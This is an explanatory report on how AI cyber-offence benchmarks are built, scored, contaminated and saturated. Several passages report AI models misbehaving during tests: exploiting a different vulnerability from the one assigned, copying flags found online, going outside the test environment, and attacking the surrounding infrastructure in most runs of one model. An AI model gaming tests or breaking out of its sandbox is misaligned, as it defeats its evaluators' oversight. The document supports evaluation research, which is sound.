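Partial credit helps a test distinguish between weaker models, but it can't separate models that all achieve full success, because there is no higher rung. Lee and Brumley's paper is dated 15 May 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI gives a model full marks for a vulnerability if any of its five attempts reaches the top rung, so the score doesn't show how often Astra's individual attempts failed.

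OpenAI suspects that Astra's 100% score is inflated because the model may have seen some of these old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, then recalled a different known one and exploited that instead. OpenAI built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 11.5%, according to noze. The new version clearly separates the two models, but the fall from 100% to 39% doesn't measure the effect of contamination alone, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full success, which is probably a stricter criterion than the one used for the 100% score.

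Partial credit is most useful when no model finishes the task. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten fairly cheap models on ten CTFs on virtual machines, with each model attempting each task three times. No agent had captured a final flag in preliminary tests. The researchers divided each task into checkpoints taken from published solutions and scored the share completed. Average scores ranged from 5% for the weakest model to 35% for GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

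Models that used more tokens didn't reliably do better. MiMo-V2 Flash used 58 million tokens per task and completed 20% of the checkpoints, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 32 million. This is consistent with AISI's result because AISI compared each model with itself at different budgets. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also limited every run to 60 steps. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 57, so the limit probably ended many of its runs, although the agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps.

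Even a practised human rater needed up to an hour to grade partial progress in one run, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one language model summarise each run and another judge it. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.78, and the best pairing of summariser and judge reached 0.72 against the humans. When a different model wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model judged them. Testers should therefore check an AI judge against human raters before relying on its partial scores.

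Checkpoints also follow one route through a task, so an agent that takes another may get too little credit, though Al-Kaswan and colleagues didn't see this happen. Because each checkpoint counts equally, a model with half the points may have completed only the easier half of the task.

### Cost per solve

AISI and Irregular calculate cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this figure first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises as the extra money prolongs runs that still fail. The most economical budget for a model on those tasks is the one with the lowest cost per success. A larger budget may still show more of the model's ability, because it may allow a few late successes that cost far more than the earlier ones.

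*Beyond Success Rate* applied a similar measure to its 117 runs per model on Cybench:

| Model | Success rate | Cost per solved puzzle | Refused runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $1.16 | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $1.45 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $3.18 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | $1.43 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | $0.42 | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | none solved | 117 |

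DeepSeek v4 Flash came close to GPT-5.5 in both success and cost, though it averaged 145 tool calls per run compared with GPT-5.5's 21. For attackers with little money, it is therefore nearly as useful as the leader, GPT-5.5, on these puzzles.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve but almost the lowest success rate. It refused most of the puzzles, and because refusals cost almost nothing, they added little to its cost per solve. A model that solves only easy tasks would also have a low cost per solve, so reports of this figure should include the success rate.

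Prices also complicate comparisons, because a developer can change them without changing the model. Irregular assumed the same price per token for GPT-6 Astra as for Sol and estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol. This estimate isolates the saving in tokens, but it isn't what a customer would pay.

### Refusals and safeguards

*Beyond Success Rate* counts refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before using any tools, so its 0% reflects its safeguards and doesn't measure its skill. Sol's low score has the same cause. After OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol's score rose 78 points, to 87.2% of the puzzles. The study doesn't attribute the rise to verification alone, because the runs took place at different times and a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. However, shifts the size of Luna's can't account for Sol's rise.

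Correcting a score for refusals afterwards works badly when there are many. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its biology tests to get an upper limit on ability. For Sol before verification, the score would be 9% if refusals counted as failures and 100% if they counted as successes. Leaving out the refused runs doesn't help much either. Sol solved all 11 remaining runs, but the study labelled only failed runs as refusals, and the puzzles that got past the safeguards may not have been typical.

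A test with safeguards off measures what the model can do, which matters if someone steals the model, bypasses its safeguards or has special access. With safeguards on, the test measures what an ordinary user can get from the model. A report has to say which result it gives and how it counts refusals. OpenAI's 100% on ExploitBench is the first kind of result and applies to Astra with access through Daybreak Blue, a restricted programme for defenders. The public version refuses even to write proof-of-concept exploits (Gooding, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*).

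## How fixed tasks are sourced, checked and kept fresh

Task quality affects a model's score, as do budgets, retries and refusals. A model may fail a task because the task is broken, or pass it because the solution was in its training data. When only one or two tasks separate the leading models, either problem can change their ranking.

### Where tasks come from

Past competitions are a convenient source of tasks because the organisers have already written the puzzles and people have already attempted them. For *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 568 puzzles from New York University's annual CSAW contest and validated 200 of them, dating from 2017 to 2023. Older puzzles often needed outdated software, so the researchers packaged each puzzle with everything it required. The drawback is that players publish their solutions, known as write-ups, after a contest ends.

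Newly written material has no write-ups, at least at first. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% on SRE-Bench, a reverse engineering test with 262 tasks. OpenAI reports that the tasks all derive from 19 privately developed programs. A model that understands one version of a program may find the other versions easier, so they provide less independent evidence than 262 unrelated tasks would.

The largest suites use historical vulnerabilities, flaws that developers have already found and patched. CyberGym takes its 1,507 tasks from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to open-source programs and records the ones that cause crashes. Each record includes a crashing input and can be used to find the patch that fixed the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated pipeline to turn such records into 920 tasks from 139 projects. ExploitGym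 has 520 tasks from ordinary applications, 185 from Chrome's V8 engine and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

These suites must be graded automatically, which limits what they can cover. CyberGym includes only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, because existing tools reliably detect such errors when a program runs. It lists logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses as gaps. A model could therefore be much better than others at finding logic flaws without scoring higher on CyberGym.

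### Checking solutions and grading difficulty

A working reference solution is the best evidence that a task is possible. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) re-ran the recorded crashing input for every task and required it to crash the program before the patch but not after. It grades models by the same rule, so a pass shows that the model triggered the flaw the patch fixed.

ExploitGym checks for a flag instead, and generates it dynamically so that a memorised one is useless. But the right flag still doesn't show which vulnerability the model exploited. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, therefore also have an AI judge read the record of the run. This second check makes a large difference:

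| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |

Mythos Preview leads by 16 tasks if any route to the flag counts, and by 37 if only the intended vulnerability counts. The stricter count is better for comparing models on identical problems, but the looser one is closer to what an attacker cares about, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

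The judges also need checking against human experts. On 58 runs that experts had labelled, a judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with them every time, while one running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two that exploited an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview. If it wrongly accepted runs at the same rate there, about five of the 157 successes would be wrong, too few to account for the lead.

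Difficulty labels are often less rigorous. Each puzzle in NYU CTF Bench is worth between 1 and 500 points, based on the opinion of the people who wrote it. With suites built from real vulnerabilities, testers can instead change a task's difficulty and measure the effect. CyberGym has four difficulty levels that give the model different amounts of information. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the vulnerabilities when it had a description and 3.5% when it had only the code. In ExploitGym, testers can switch standard defences on or off. When Wang and colleagues turned them on and re-ran the tasks that models had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

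A suite with harder settings can stay informative for a while after models saturate the easier version. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* points out that companies still mostly publish CyberGym results for the version with vulnerability descriptions, and urges them to move to harder settings. A harder setting doesn't remove contamination, though, because the underlying vulnerabilities stay the same.

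### How faults lower the ceiling

All three suites below contain faulty tasks that a perfect model might fail. The last column assumes that it would fail all of them.

| Suite | Fault | Share of tasks | Effective ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Description too vague | About 5% | 95% |
| NYU CTF Bench, as distributed | Missing files or unusable setup | 21 of 210 | 90% |
| ExploitGym | Vulnerability can't produce the required result | 30% to 40% | 60% to 70% |

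The CyberGym figure comes from Epoch AI, and the suite's own quality check supports it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to filter out tasks with poor descriptions, then had people inspect 300 of the remaining tasks. The inspectors found that 4% of these had inadequate descriptions.

CyberGym has other faults besides vague descriptions. depthfirst, a security company with its own internal tests, found failures caused by limits in the test software and by descriptions that didn't match the patch. It puts the practical ceiling between 90% and 95%, and thinks that differences within that range may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. It also reports that several companies now claim scores above 90%. If those companies followed the standard rules, the 83.8% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 was still some way below the ceiling.

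CyberGym found another kind of fault by examining answers that its grader had rejected. In 18 cases the original patch was incomplete, so a correct answer could still crash the "fixed" program and count as a failure. CyberGym replaced those versions with fully patched ones. The failures of a high-scoring model are therefore worth inspecting, because grading errors may account for a larger share of them.

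NYU CTF Bench shows that a manual check at the start isn't enough. Shao and colleagues verified the setup of each of their 200 tasks, but Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, later examined 210 tasks from the suite and found 26 that needed attention. Nine lacked server setup files, seven relied on internal networks or web addresses that no longer worked, and five were missing essential material. The other five only looked faulty because they apparently contained deliberate false flags or hidden files. Lee and colleagues rebuilt about ten tasks but could not repair the five with missing material.

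ExploitGym's ceiling is the least certain. Its tasks start from an input that triggers a vulnerability, but nobody has written a working exploit for each one, and some of the vulnerabilities may not be exploitable at all. The estimate that 60% to 70% of the tasks are possible comes from the developers' private correspondence with Epoch AI. In the original experiments, all the models' runs together solved 239 tasks, or 27%, so at least that share is possible. If the low end of the estimate is right, another 300 tasks are possible that no model had solved.

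Better models will raise the share of tasks proven solvable, but a failure never proves that a task is impossible. Reference exploits would show which tasks are solvable, but they would also be complete solutions that could leak. Wang and colleagues see the scarcity of published solutions as some protection against contamination.

A faulty grader can also limit scores even when the tasks are sound. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in browser engines, and its public grader checks whether a submission triggers the right one. OpenAI found that the grader couldn't trace causes accurately enough, which capped the scores. OpenAI added an AI agent to audit each submission and sent the improvement to the suite's maintainer.

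### Contamination and solution lookup

Faults make models look weaker than they are, but models can also look stronger than they are if they have access to solutions. Contamination occurs when a task or its solution is in the training data. Solution lookup occurs when an agent finds the answer during the test, online or elsewhere, and submits it. Cutting off the internet prevents online lookup, but the model may still have memorised the solution. Using a model trained before the tasks appeared prevents contamination, but the model can still search for a write-up.

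Lee and colleagues measured lookup by adding web search to an existing agent, D-CIPHER, and running it on NYU CTF Bench. The success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 cases of lookup in the logs. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other 8.

Those 71 cases could account for the whole improvement. Across three models and 180 tasks, the two percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solves, a difference of 62. The agent might have solved some of the 71 without help, so lookup may not explain every extra solve. Still, little of the rise is good evidence of better problem-solving.

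The experiment doesn't show how often agents look for answers unprompted, because the instructions required every attempt to begin with a web search. Lee and colleagues defend this requirement by saying that human players also start by searching for relevant techniques. Blocking the web therefore removes a legitimate tool along with the answers.

Isolation can also fail. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models, while attempting ExploitGym, went outside the test for information they needed to complete it. OpenAI now uses a revised 869-task version that stays offline throughout each run. It also built a simulated test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

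Contamination is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the logs. One approach is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Wang and colleagues did this for CyberGym:

| Model | Vulnerabilities disclosed before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
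| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer vulnerabilities, and none of the differences is statistically significant. This is evidence against heavy contamination, but each model had only 88 to 142 newer tasks. Even GPT-4.1's drop in score of about two fifths could be due to chance in a sample this small.

### Old puzzles against live contests

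Lee and colleagues built CTFusion, which enters agents in live contests to test them on previously unpublished puzzles. The agents share one team account so that they don't crowd the scoreboard. The software keeps each agent's progress separate and passes only the first correct flag for each puzzle to the contest, so one agent's success doesn't help another.

Two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, each ran with three models in five live contests in July and August 2025. Each agent had up to three attempts per puzzle, at about $3 per attempt. The same six agent-model combinations then ran on 180 tasks from the older NYU CTF Bench. Their average success rate was 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in the live contests.

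| Model | Agent | NYU CTF Bench | Live contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |

Every combination did at least twice as well on the old suite. For GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the live puzzles may simply have been harder.

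Lee and colleagues checked this using the weights that CTFtime, a contest-tracking website, assigns to each event. The weights draw on participation, past results and community votes, and are a rough measure of difficulty. They averaged 31.64 for the contests behind NYU CTF Bench and 39.64 for the live ones, so the live contests were somewhat harder by this measure.

The higher average comes entirely from two contests, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF. The other three had weights of about 24.5, below the old suite's average, so if difficulty explained the whole gap, agents should have done at least as well in those three as on the old suite. The published percentages and rankings show that they did worse. These figures imply 66 solves across 176 live puzzles and six combinations, and at least seven of those solves were at UIUCTF and SekaiCTF. That leaves at most 59 solves in the other three contests,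 a success rate of no more than 9.1%, well below the old suite's 14.4%.

Difficulty, as measured by CTFtime's event weights, therefore explains only part of the gap, though a low-weight event can still contain hard puzzles. Contamination could plausibly explain the rest, since write-ups for the old puzzles had been online for years before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Lee and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive".

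They also told D-CIPHER to rely on its own reasoning rather than prior knowledge of the puzzles. Its average success rate on NYU CTF Bench with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This drop is weak evidence of contamination because it amounts to only 14 solves out of 360, and the instruction may have reduced the models' use of general security knowledge as well as memorized solutions.

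The models were already old when the study appeared in 2026. Anthropic had retired the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the last experiment, and much stronger models had nearly saturated Cybench by the end of 2025. The twofold gap therefore can't be used to correct newer models' scores. A model that can solve nearly any puzzle unaided gains little from memorised solutions, but it has also had more opportunity to train on them.

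The three models ranked the same on the old suite and in the live contests. This suggests that contamination may inflate scores without changing the ranking, but three models from the same period are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Live contests, recent vulnerabilities and private suites

Testers can keep tasks fresh by entering live contests, collecting recent vulnerabilities or keeping a suite private. They can also rewrite old tasks so that memorised answers no longer work.

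Live contests offer the clearest protection against contamination, and outsiders can examine the puzzles afterwards. But each contest happens only once, and Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Scores from different contests also can't be compared directly, because difficulty varies so much. To measure progress, a tester would have to enter an older model alongside the new one each time. Once the write-ups are published, the puzzles are no fresher than those in any other public suite.

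Vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's training are easier to test repeatedly. OpenAI drew its replacement set for ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. But the set has only 20 vulnerabilities, so each is worth five percentage points, and it may differ from the original in difficulty as well as date.

Such a set also goes out of date. A model trained on data from late 2026 may have seen these vulnerabilities, so OpenAI will need newer ones. Safety precautions can shorten the set's useful life further. Wang and colleagues included a vulnerability in CyberGym only if its patch was at least three months old, to avoid putting unpatched systems at risk. Automated pipelines like the one behind CyberGym-E2E could make it easier to replace tasks often, if the tasks they produce are sound.

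A private suite can last longer because its solutions never appear online. Irregular's suites are private, and so is OpenAI's internal suite, Sandbox Bench. Astra solved 10 of its 22 challenges and Sol solved one. All but one of the vulnerabilities used in the challenges are zero-days, so OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software while it reports the vulnerabilities to the software's makers.

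Outsiders can't check tasks that are kept secret. Lee and colleagues could find the faults in NYU CTF Bench, and OpenAI could find the flaw in SEC-bench Pro's grader, because both suites were public. Only Irregular and its partners can check the two Atomic Challenges that Astra never solved, which may be very hard or may be broken. If both are broken, the highest possible score on the 22-task suite is 91% rather than 100%.

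Comparing scores between laboratories also requires trusting the test's owner. Before Epoch AI included Irregular's CyScenarioBench in its index, it had to ask the company whether the scores that different developers had published were comparable, and Irregular confirmed that they were. For a private web-hacking test by the security company XBOW, Epoch AI couldn't confirm any details beyond the published chart.

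### Classified testing in the United States

The American government plans to go further than private test suites by using classified tests, which Executive Order 14409 requires. Under the order (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for defining the category. Developers can choose whether to give the government early access, but they can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

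Keeping the tests classified has advantages. Developers can't train on tasks they never see, and the tests may draw on vulnerabilities that would be dangerous to publish. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also doesn't require a public ranking.

But it does require sound tasks, and undetected faults would be dangerous because broken tasks make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose that a tenth of the tasks in a classified suite were impossible, as may be true of NYU CTF Bench as distributed, and that the agency set its threshold at 95%. A model that solved every working task would score 90% and avoid designation. Only the agency and those it chose to admit could find the broken tasks, whereas outside researchers could find them in a public suite.

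## Generated variants of tasks

Writing tasks by hand is slow and expensive, so testers have tried to automate it. Software can generate tasks in two ways. It can rewrite the surface of an existing task, for example by renaming variables or adding useless code, without changing the weakness or its solution. This produces a task family, a set of variants that share the same solution, and may prevent models from succeeding with memorised answers. Software can also produce a new task with a weakness, or a combination of weaknesses, that no earlier task contained. Only this second kind of task can test a skill that the old tasks didn't require.

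### Generators before language models

Contest organisers first used generated tasks to catch cheating. *Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Burket, Chapman and colleagues) describes how picoCTF gave teams different versions of some puzzles in 2014. The organisers made each version by filling a template with a new flag and sometimes other random values, such as an encryption key. About 14% of teams submitted a flag from another version at least once, probably because they had copied it.

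Even these small changes could affect difficulty. One of the 100 versions of a decryption puzzle happened to get a key of zero, which left the message unencrypted. Teams usually submitted about ten wrong answers for every right one, but on that version right answers outnumbered wrong ones by more than two to one. In another puzzle, a faulty grader rejected correct answers in about one version in thirteen. The organisers had tested several versions by hand but missed the fault.

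Burket and colleagues also built prototypes that changed the problem itself, but kept them out of the contest because they couldn't ensure that all versions were equally hard. They expected generation to work better for beginners' puzzles than for hard ones. Beginners need to practise known techniques, and a program can keep varying the details. A hard puzzle often depends on a rare flaw or an unexpected combination of flaws, which is no longer surprising in a copy. This is a serious problem for AI testing because only hard tasks are still informative about the best models.

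*Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) randomises whole practice machines. A teacher might ask for one weakness that lets an attacker in and another that gives full control. SecGen then picks an operating system, services and vulnerabilities that fit. The combinations can be new, but they are built from a library of human-written modules.

Researchers who build bug-finding tools also generate flaws, because they need programs with known flaws to measure how many a tool misses. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that plants memory errors in existing C programs. Each error comes with an input that triggers it, proving that the error is real. Planting one in a program of 13,000 lines took about 15 seconds.

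A year later, *AutoCTF* (Hulin, Davis and colleagues) extended LAVA and ran a small contest with four generated tasks and four hand-made ones. LAVA found more than 36,000 possible flaws to plant in two programs of a few hundred lines each. Turning one into a task took about an hour, while planting a flaw by hand took from tens of minutes to several hours. An expert then needed several more hours to confirm that a flaw was exploitable, whether LAVA or a person had planted it, so automation sped up only the quicker part of the work. Few teams took part, and the winners solved four of the eight tasks, so the contest can't show whether the generated tasks were as hard as the hand-made ones.

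In a much larger experiment, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) found that planted flaws were too easy to detect. It tested eight fuzzers, which are crash-finding programs like those behind Google's OSS-Fuzz, for more than 80 years of processor time. Three of the target programs contained 204 planted flaws and 50 publicly known natural ones. Across all the experiments, the fuzzers found 155 of these planted flaws and none of the natural ones.

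Bundt and colleagues think the difference may arise because the planted flaws lay close to code that the fuzzers reached easily. Flaws planted with newer methods were harder to find, but still easier than natural ones. Roy, Pandey and colleagues, who built a rival system, had also noted that planted flaws differ from natural ones in several ways. Language models search differently from fuzzers, so the gap may be a different size for them. But the experiment shows that a suite of planted flaws can approach saturation while natural flaws in the same programs are still too hard to find.

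### Evolve-CTF

Evolve-CTF applies surface rewriting to AI tests. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) started with 16 Python puzzles, 14 from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench. They chose puzzles that models from the first half of 2025 solved reliably, because a variant of an unsolved puzzle would reveal little.

Each family has 24 members, including the original. Evolve-CTF can rename everything in the code and insert useless loops, conditions, functions or comments, one kind at a time or all four together. It can also pass the result through PyObfuscator, a separate tool that encrypts text and compresses the code. None of these changes affects what the program does. Evolve-CTF confirms that a variant is still solvable by running the puzzle's reference solution on it.

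Honarvar and colleagues tested 13 configurations of nine models, running each five times on every variant, for a total of 24,960 runs. Each run was limited to 200,000 tokens and three flag submissions.

| Change to the original puzzle | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Renaming | 97.3% |
| Comments, with or without renaming | 96.1% to 97.0% |
| Loops, conditions or functions | 88.5% to 95.1% |
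| Loops, conditions or functions, plus renaming | 81.2% to 91.0% |
| All four insertions together | 64.0% |
| All four insertions, plus renaming | 55.7% |
| PyObfuscator, alone or after other changes (12 variants) | 22.9% to 28.8% |

The models didn't depend on helpful names or tidy code. A single kind of insertion rarely stopped them, but combining the kinds had a larger effect than expected from their separate results. Enabling more reasoning made little difference.

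Three of the 16 puzzles hardly separated the models. To solve them, a model only has to run the program it receives, sometimes with input, so it can ignore the changes to the code. Honarvar and colleagues see a strong case for dropping such puzzles from AI tests.

These three puzzles also raise the averages, since they make up almost 19% of the set. Assuming models always solved them, the success rate on the other 13 was about 56% with all four insertions, 45% with renaming added, and 5% to 12% with PyObfuscator. Ten of the 24 variants were therefore easy for most models, and twelve were nearly impossible within the token cap. The other two were of intermediate difficulty, where a test is most informative, and the models differed more on them.

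Honarvar and colleagues ranked the configurations by how often each one beat another on the same variant, counting a tie as half a win. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 60.4% and Magistral Medium last with 39.5%. Both were clearly separated from the rest, but among the eleven configurations in between, each one's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

### Whether obfuscation is difficulty

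A task family tests whether a model that can solve a puzzle still solves it when the code looks different. Honarvar and colleagues state explicitly that task families do not test new security skills. Since the security problem is no harder than before, a fall from 98% to 56% is evidence about robustness.

The fall seems to reflect mostly extra work, since about 98% of the failed runs ended at the token cap and only 1% ended with three wrong flags. Models made almost twice as many tool calls on the variants with all four insertions as on the originals. In two attempts at one obfuscated puzzle, DeepSeek V3.2 quickly recognised that the code was compressed. It solved the puzzle in one attempt, but in the other an error in its own script misled it until too few tokens remained.

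The cap of 200,000 tokens was generous for the original puzzles, but AISI has allowed 250 times as many in its large-budget tests. Honarvar and colleagues didn't try larger budgets because of the cost. They argue that more tokens might let some failed runs succeed but wouldn't change the finding that the variants take more effort. They are right, but the scores still understate the models' ability, as scores under any tight cap do.

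But budget can't explain every such drop. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, noticed that an agent could find a CyberGym vulnerability in one version of a program and miss it in the next, even though both versions worked the same way and had the same flaw. To learn whether ordinary edits could protect software from attackers' agents, they collected 21 common kinds of edit from real code histories, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had a language model apply them to CyberGym programs. The agents received only the code, with no description of the flaw.

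A reference solution can show that a flaw is still there, but not that the rest of the program is unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran each program's own tests, compared its behaviour before and after the edit on inputs collected during 48 hours of fuzzing, and replayed the input known to trigger the flaw. They acknowledge that these checks don't prove that the two versions are equivalent.

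| System | Original code | Six standard rewrites | 21 natural edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine model and scaffold combinations | 32.8% | 26.9% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex scaffold | 63.3% | 45.0% | 36.8% |

The standard rewrites include renaming and adding useless code, as in Evolve-CTF. With four times the usual budget, GPT-5.6 Sol still did about 20 points worse on code with natural edits than on the original code. In a sample of 109 failed runs, about 80% ended because the agent submitted an input that didn't trigger any flaw, and 20% because it ran out of budget. The edits misled the agent as well as slowing it down.

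Part of the drop may come from task selection, because Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in the original version. If success varies unpredictably between versions of a program, this choice favours the originals, and almost any edit will seem to make a task harder. Consistent with this, performance also fell when they applied some of the edits in reverse. But selection can't easily explain why natural edits lowered performance more than standard rewrites did, so some of the effect is probably real.

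The edits have a real effect on scores, but that doesn't make them useful for telling models apart. GPT-6 Sol solved 53.3% of the original tasks with Codex, 30.0% with Claude Code and 20.0% with DeepSeek's scaffold. With natural edits, the three scores fell to 32.2%, 16.7% and 11.5%. Each fell by about two fifths, so the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 33 points to 21. To restore the gaps between models in a saturated suite, a change has to lower the weaker models' scores more than the stronger models' scores.

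Adding decoys is another way to change a task without changing its solution. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) put fake flags, misleading hints and false web addresses into 11 web puzzles. Agents that still found the real flag typically needed 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. The effect on success ranged from none to the loss of every previous success. Golinelli and colleagues describe this as a burden added by deception that leaves the puzzle's intrinsic difficulty unchanged.

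Robustness is worth measuring because real code is often confusing, and a model used in attacks has to cope with that. But a model that fails a disguised beginners' puzzle may still solve an undisguised expert one. Reporting its score on disguised puzzles as the limit of its hacking skill would underestimate the model.

### Generated networks

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produces new combinations of weaknesses by assembling simulated networks from 239 systems with publicly known vulnerabilities. Agents first attack each system separately and record what access the attack requires and what access it gives. *RangeFactory* then places three systems in a network so that each successful attack should make the next one possible.

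To check each candidate network, Jiang and colleagues had an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt the whole route with instructions for each step. They kept only the 1,148 of 1,840 candidates that the agent completed. The remaining networks contain 287 different attack chains, each in four network sizes.

This check filters out many faulty candidates that a simpler one would miss. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 had working machines and services, but the agent could complete the attack in only 120 of those. If Jiang and colleagues had accepted all 190, more than a third would have had no known solution, and the highest achievable score could have been as low as 63%.

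The check also discards some sound networks that are too hard for the checking agent. When a stronger model, Kimi-K3, retried 150 rejected networks, it completed 12. The hardest networks, which would separate the best models, are the most likely to be missing. The remaining networks can still be difficult because the models under test don't get the instructions.

Each model had one attempt at every network, limited to 300 turns and one hour:

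| Model | First system, with hints | All three systems, with hints | All three systems, without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 4.5% |

The hints include a map of the network and the name of the vulnerability in each target system. Without them, a model gets only a starting address and a goal. The hints matter far more than network size. Extra machines mostly add work, as useless code does in a puzzle. Going from about 7 visible machines to 50 lowered success by roughly 10 points but raised tool calls by 51% to 74%.

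These scores are well away from 0% and 100%, at least with hints, so the test can separate the four models. How well it does so depends on how independent the networks are. The 5-point gap between GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably between 1.2 and about 2.5 standard errors. The lower figure applies if the four sizes of each chain are so alike that they amount to one task, and the higher applies if all 1,148 networks count as independent tasks.

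GPT-5.6 Luna's score is also hard to interpret, because Jiang and colleagues count refusals and early stops as failures. Luna made far fewer tool calls than the other models, so refusals and early stops may partly explain its low score.

Other generators produce many networks that satisfy a set of rules. Skandylas and Asplund (2026), in *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios*, describe each kind of network in formal logic and use a solver to list the arrangements that fit. They have released 100,000 of them for training people and software agents. Their generator adds obstacles like those in video games where a player must find a key before opening a lock. They list solvability and varied difficulty among the properties a generator should have, and define difficulty as the effort needed to finish a scenario.

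Language models can also write the network descriptions. *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations* (2026) describes a process that keeps a generated network if it passes consistency checks and runs in a simulator. Those checks catch broken networks but can miss trivial ones. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about ARCeR, which builds cyber ranges from written descriptions. The survey describes avoiding ranges that are "structurally correct but substantively limited" as an open problem.

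### Generated tasks and the strongest models

No published results yet show that a generator can produce tasks that separate the strongest models. The newest models in the Evolve-CTF experiment date from December 2025. Jiang and colleagues tested more recent models, but not GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's Mythos models. Zhu and colleagues included Claude Mythos 5.2, but they designed their experiment to measure how edits affect each system, and differences in scaffolds make the models themselves hard to compare.

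RangeFactory's networks without hints are the most promising candidates, since Kimi-K3, the best of the four models, completed only 15.4% of them. But that score doesn't show how a stronger model would do. Having many variants doesn't prevent saturation either. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of SRE-Bench, whose many tasks come from a few programs.

Generated networks can also lose their novelty. Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 records of agents attacking their networks, partly as possible training material. A model trained on those records would have practised on the same 287 attack chains that the test uses.

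## Simulated company networks

The networks that RangeFactory generates require an agent to break into three systems in a row. Hand-built cyber ranges can require much longer attacks, but they may take months to build. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. AISI had spent five months building the range and was using it for the first time.

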